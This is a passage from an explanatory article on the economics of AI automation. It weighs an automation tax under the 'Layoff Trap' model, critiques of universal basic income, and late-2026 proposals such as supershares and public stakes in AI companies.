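$35,000 × (1 − 1/7) = $30,000

With this tax, the firm gains $70,000 − $5,000 − $30,000 = $35,000 from automating a job, so it stops after automating 35 per cent of its jobs. The government raises $10,500 for each job the industry started with, and it could spend the money on retraining or wage insurance. A worker who believed the tax was coming would also have less reason to fear for her job, although firms might rush to automate before it began.

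Santens objects that the model makes a UBI useless by assumption, because it treats the payment as a constant that has no effect on what people do after a layoff. He argues that a secure income would help people retrain, start businesses or wait for better jobs, so they would recover more of their lost pay. Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their result doesn't cover every kind of UBI.

He is right about the assumption, but if his argument holds, a UBI would only work more like the benefits for displaced workers, which leave firms automating too much. People who wait for better jobs also earn less in the meantime. He cites research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment and slightly increased part-time work. That counts against the fear that people would stop working, but it doesn't show that the dividend helped displaced workers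 find better-paid jobs.

More importantly, he argues that automation is usually useful and that the harm comes from making people's incomes depend on their jobs. In the Layoff Trap model, a UBI raises sales even though it doesn't slow automation, so the model gives no reason to reject a UBI as a way to support demand if the worry is a recession.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that when layoffs reduce demand, prices fall and people buy more, which limits the decline. But prices already fall in the Layoff Trap model, and firms still automate too much. His argument is stronger against the idea that total output must keep shrinking.

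An automation tax also has practical problems. The tax office would have to decide what counts as an automated job, for example when a company uses AI and hires fewer graduates. Firms could move the work abroad. If displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, the right tax would be zero. If they found better jobs, the government should subsidise automation instead.

Some proposals would tax AI use directly, for instance by charging for each token (a small unit of text) that a model processes. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* objects that nobody knows which companies will profit, since cheap AI might mostly enrich firms that own valuable data. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a tax meant to raise money, but it matters less if the tax is meant to change how many jobs firms automate.

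### Proposals in late 2026

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to share the gains from AI. The survey by Growiec and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers a UBI, taxes on capital, computing power, robots and tokens, and two plans for shared ownership. Under one plan, large firms would put part of their market value into a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. The other, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, would give the public shares in AI companies. Santens wants his share fund to pay everyone a dividend, and he also supports taxes on land and financial transactions.

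Several of these plans depend on international cooperation, because owners can move capital to countries with lower taxes. The supershares plan is meant to avoid this problem by basing each company's contribution on its sales within the country. No country has yet made a UBI permanent, and workers deciding whether to buy a car can't count on payments that have only been proposed in research papers.
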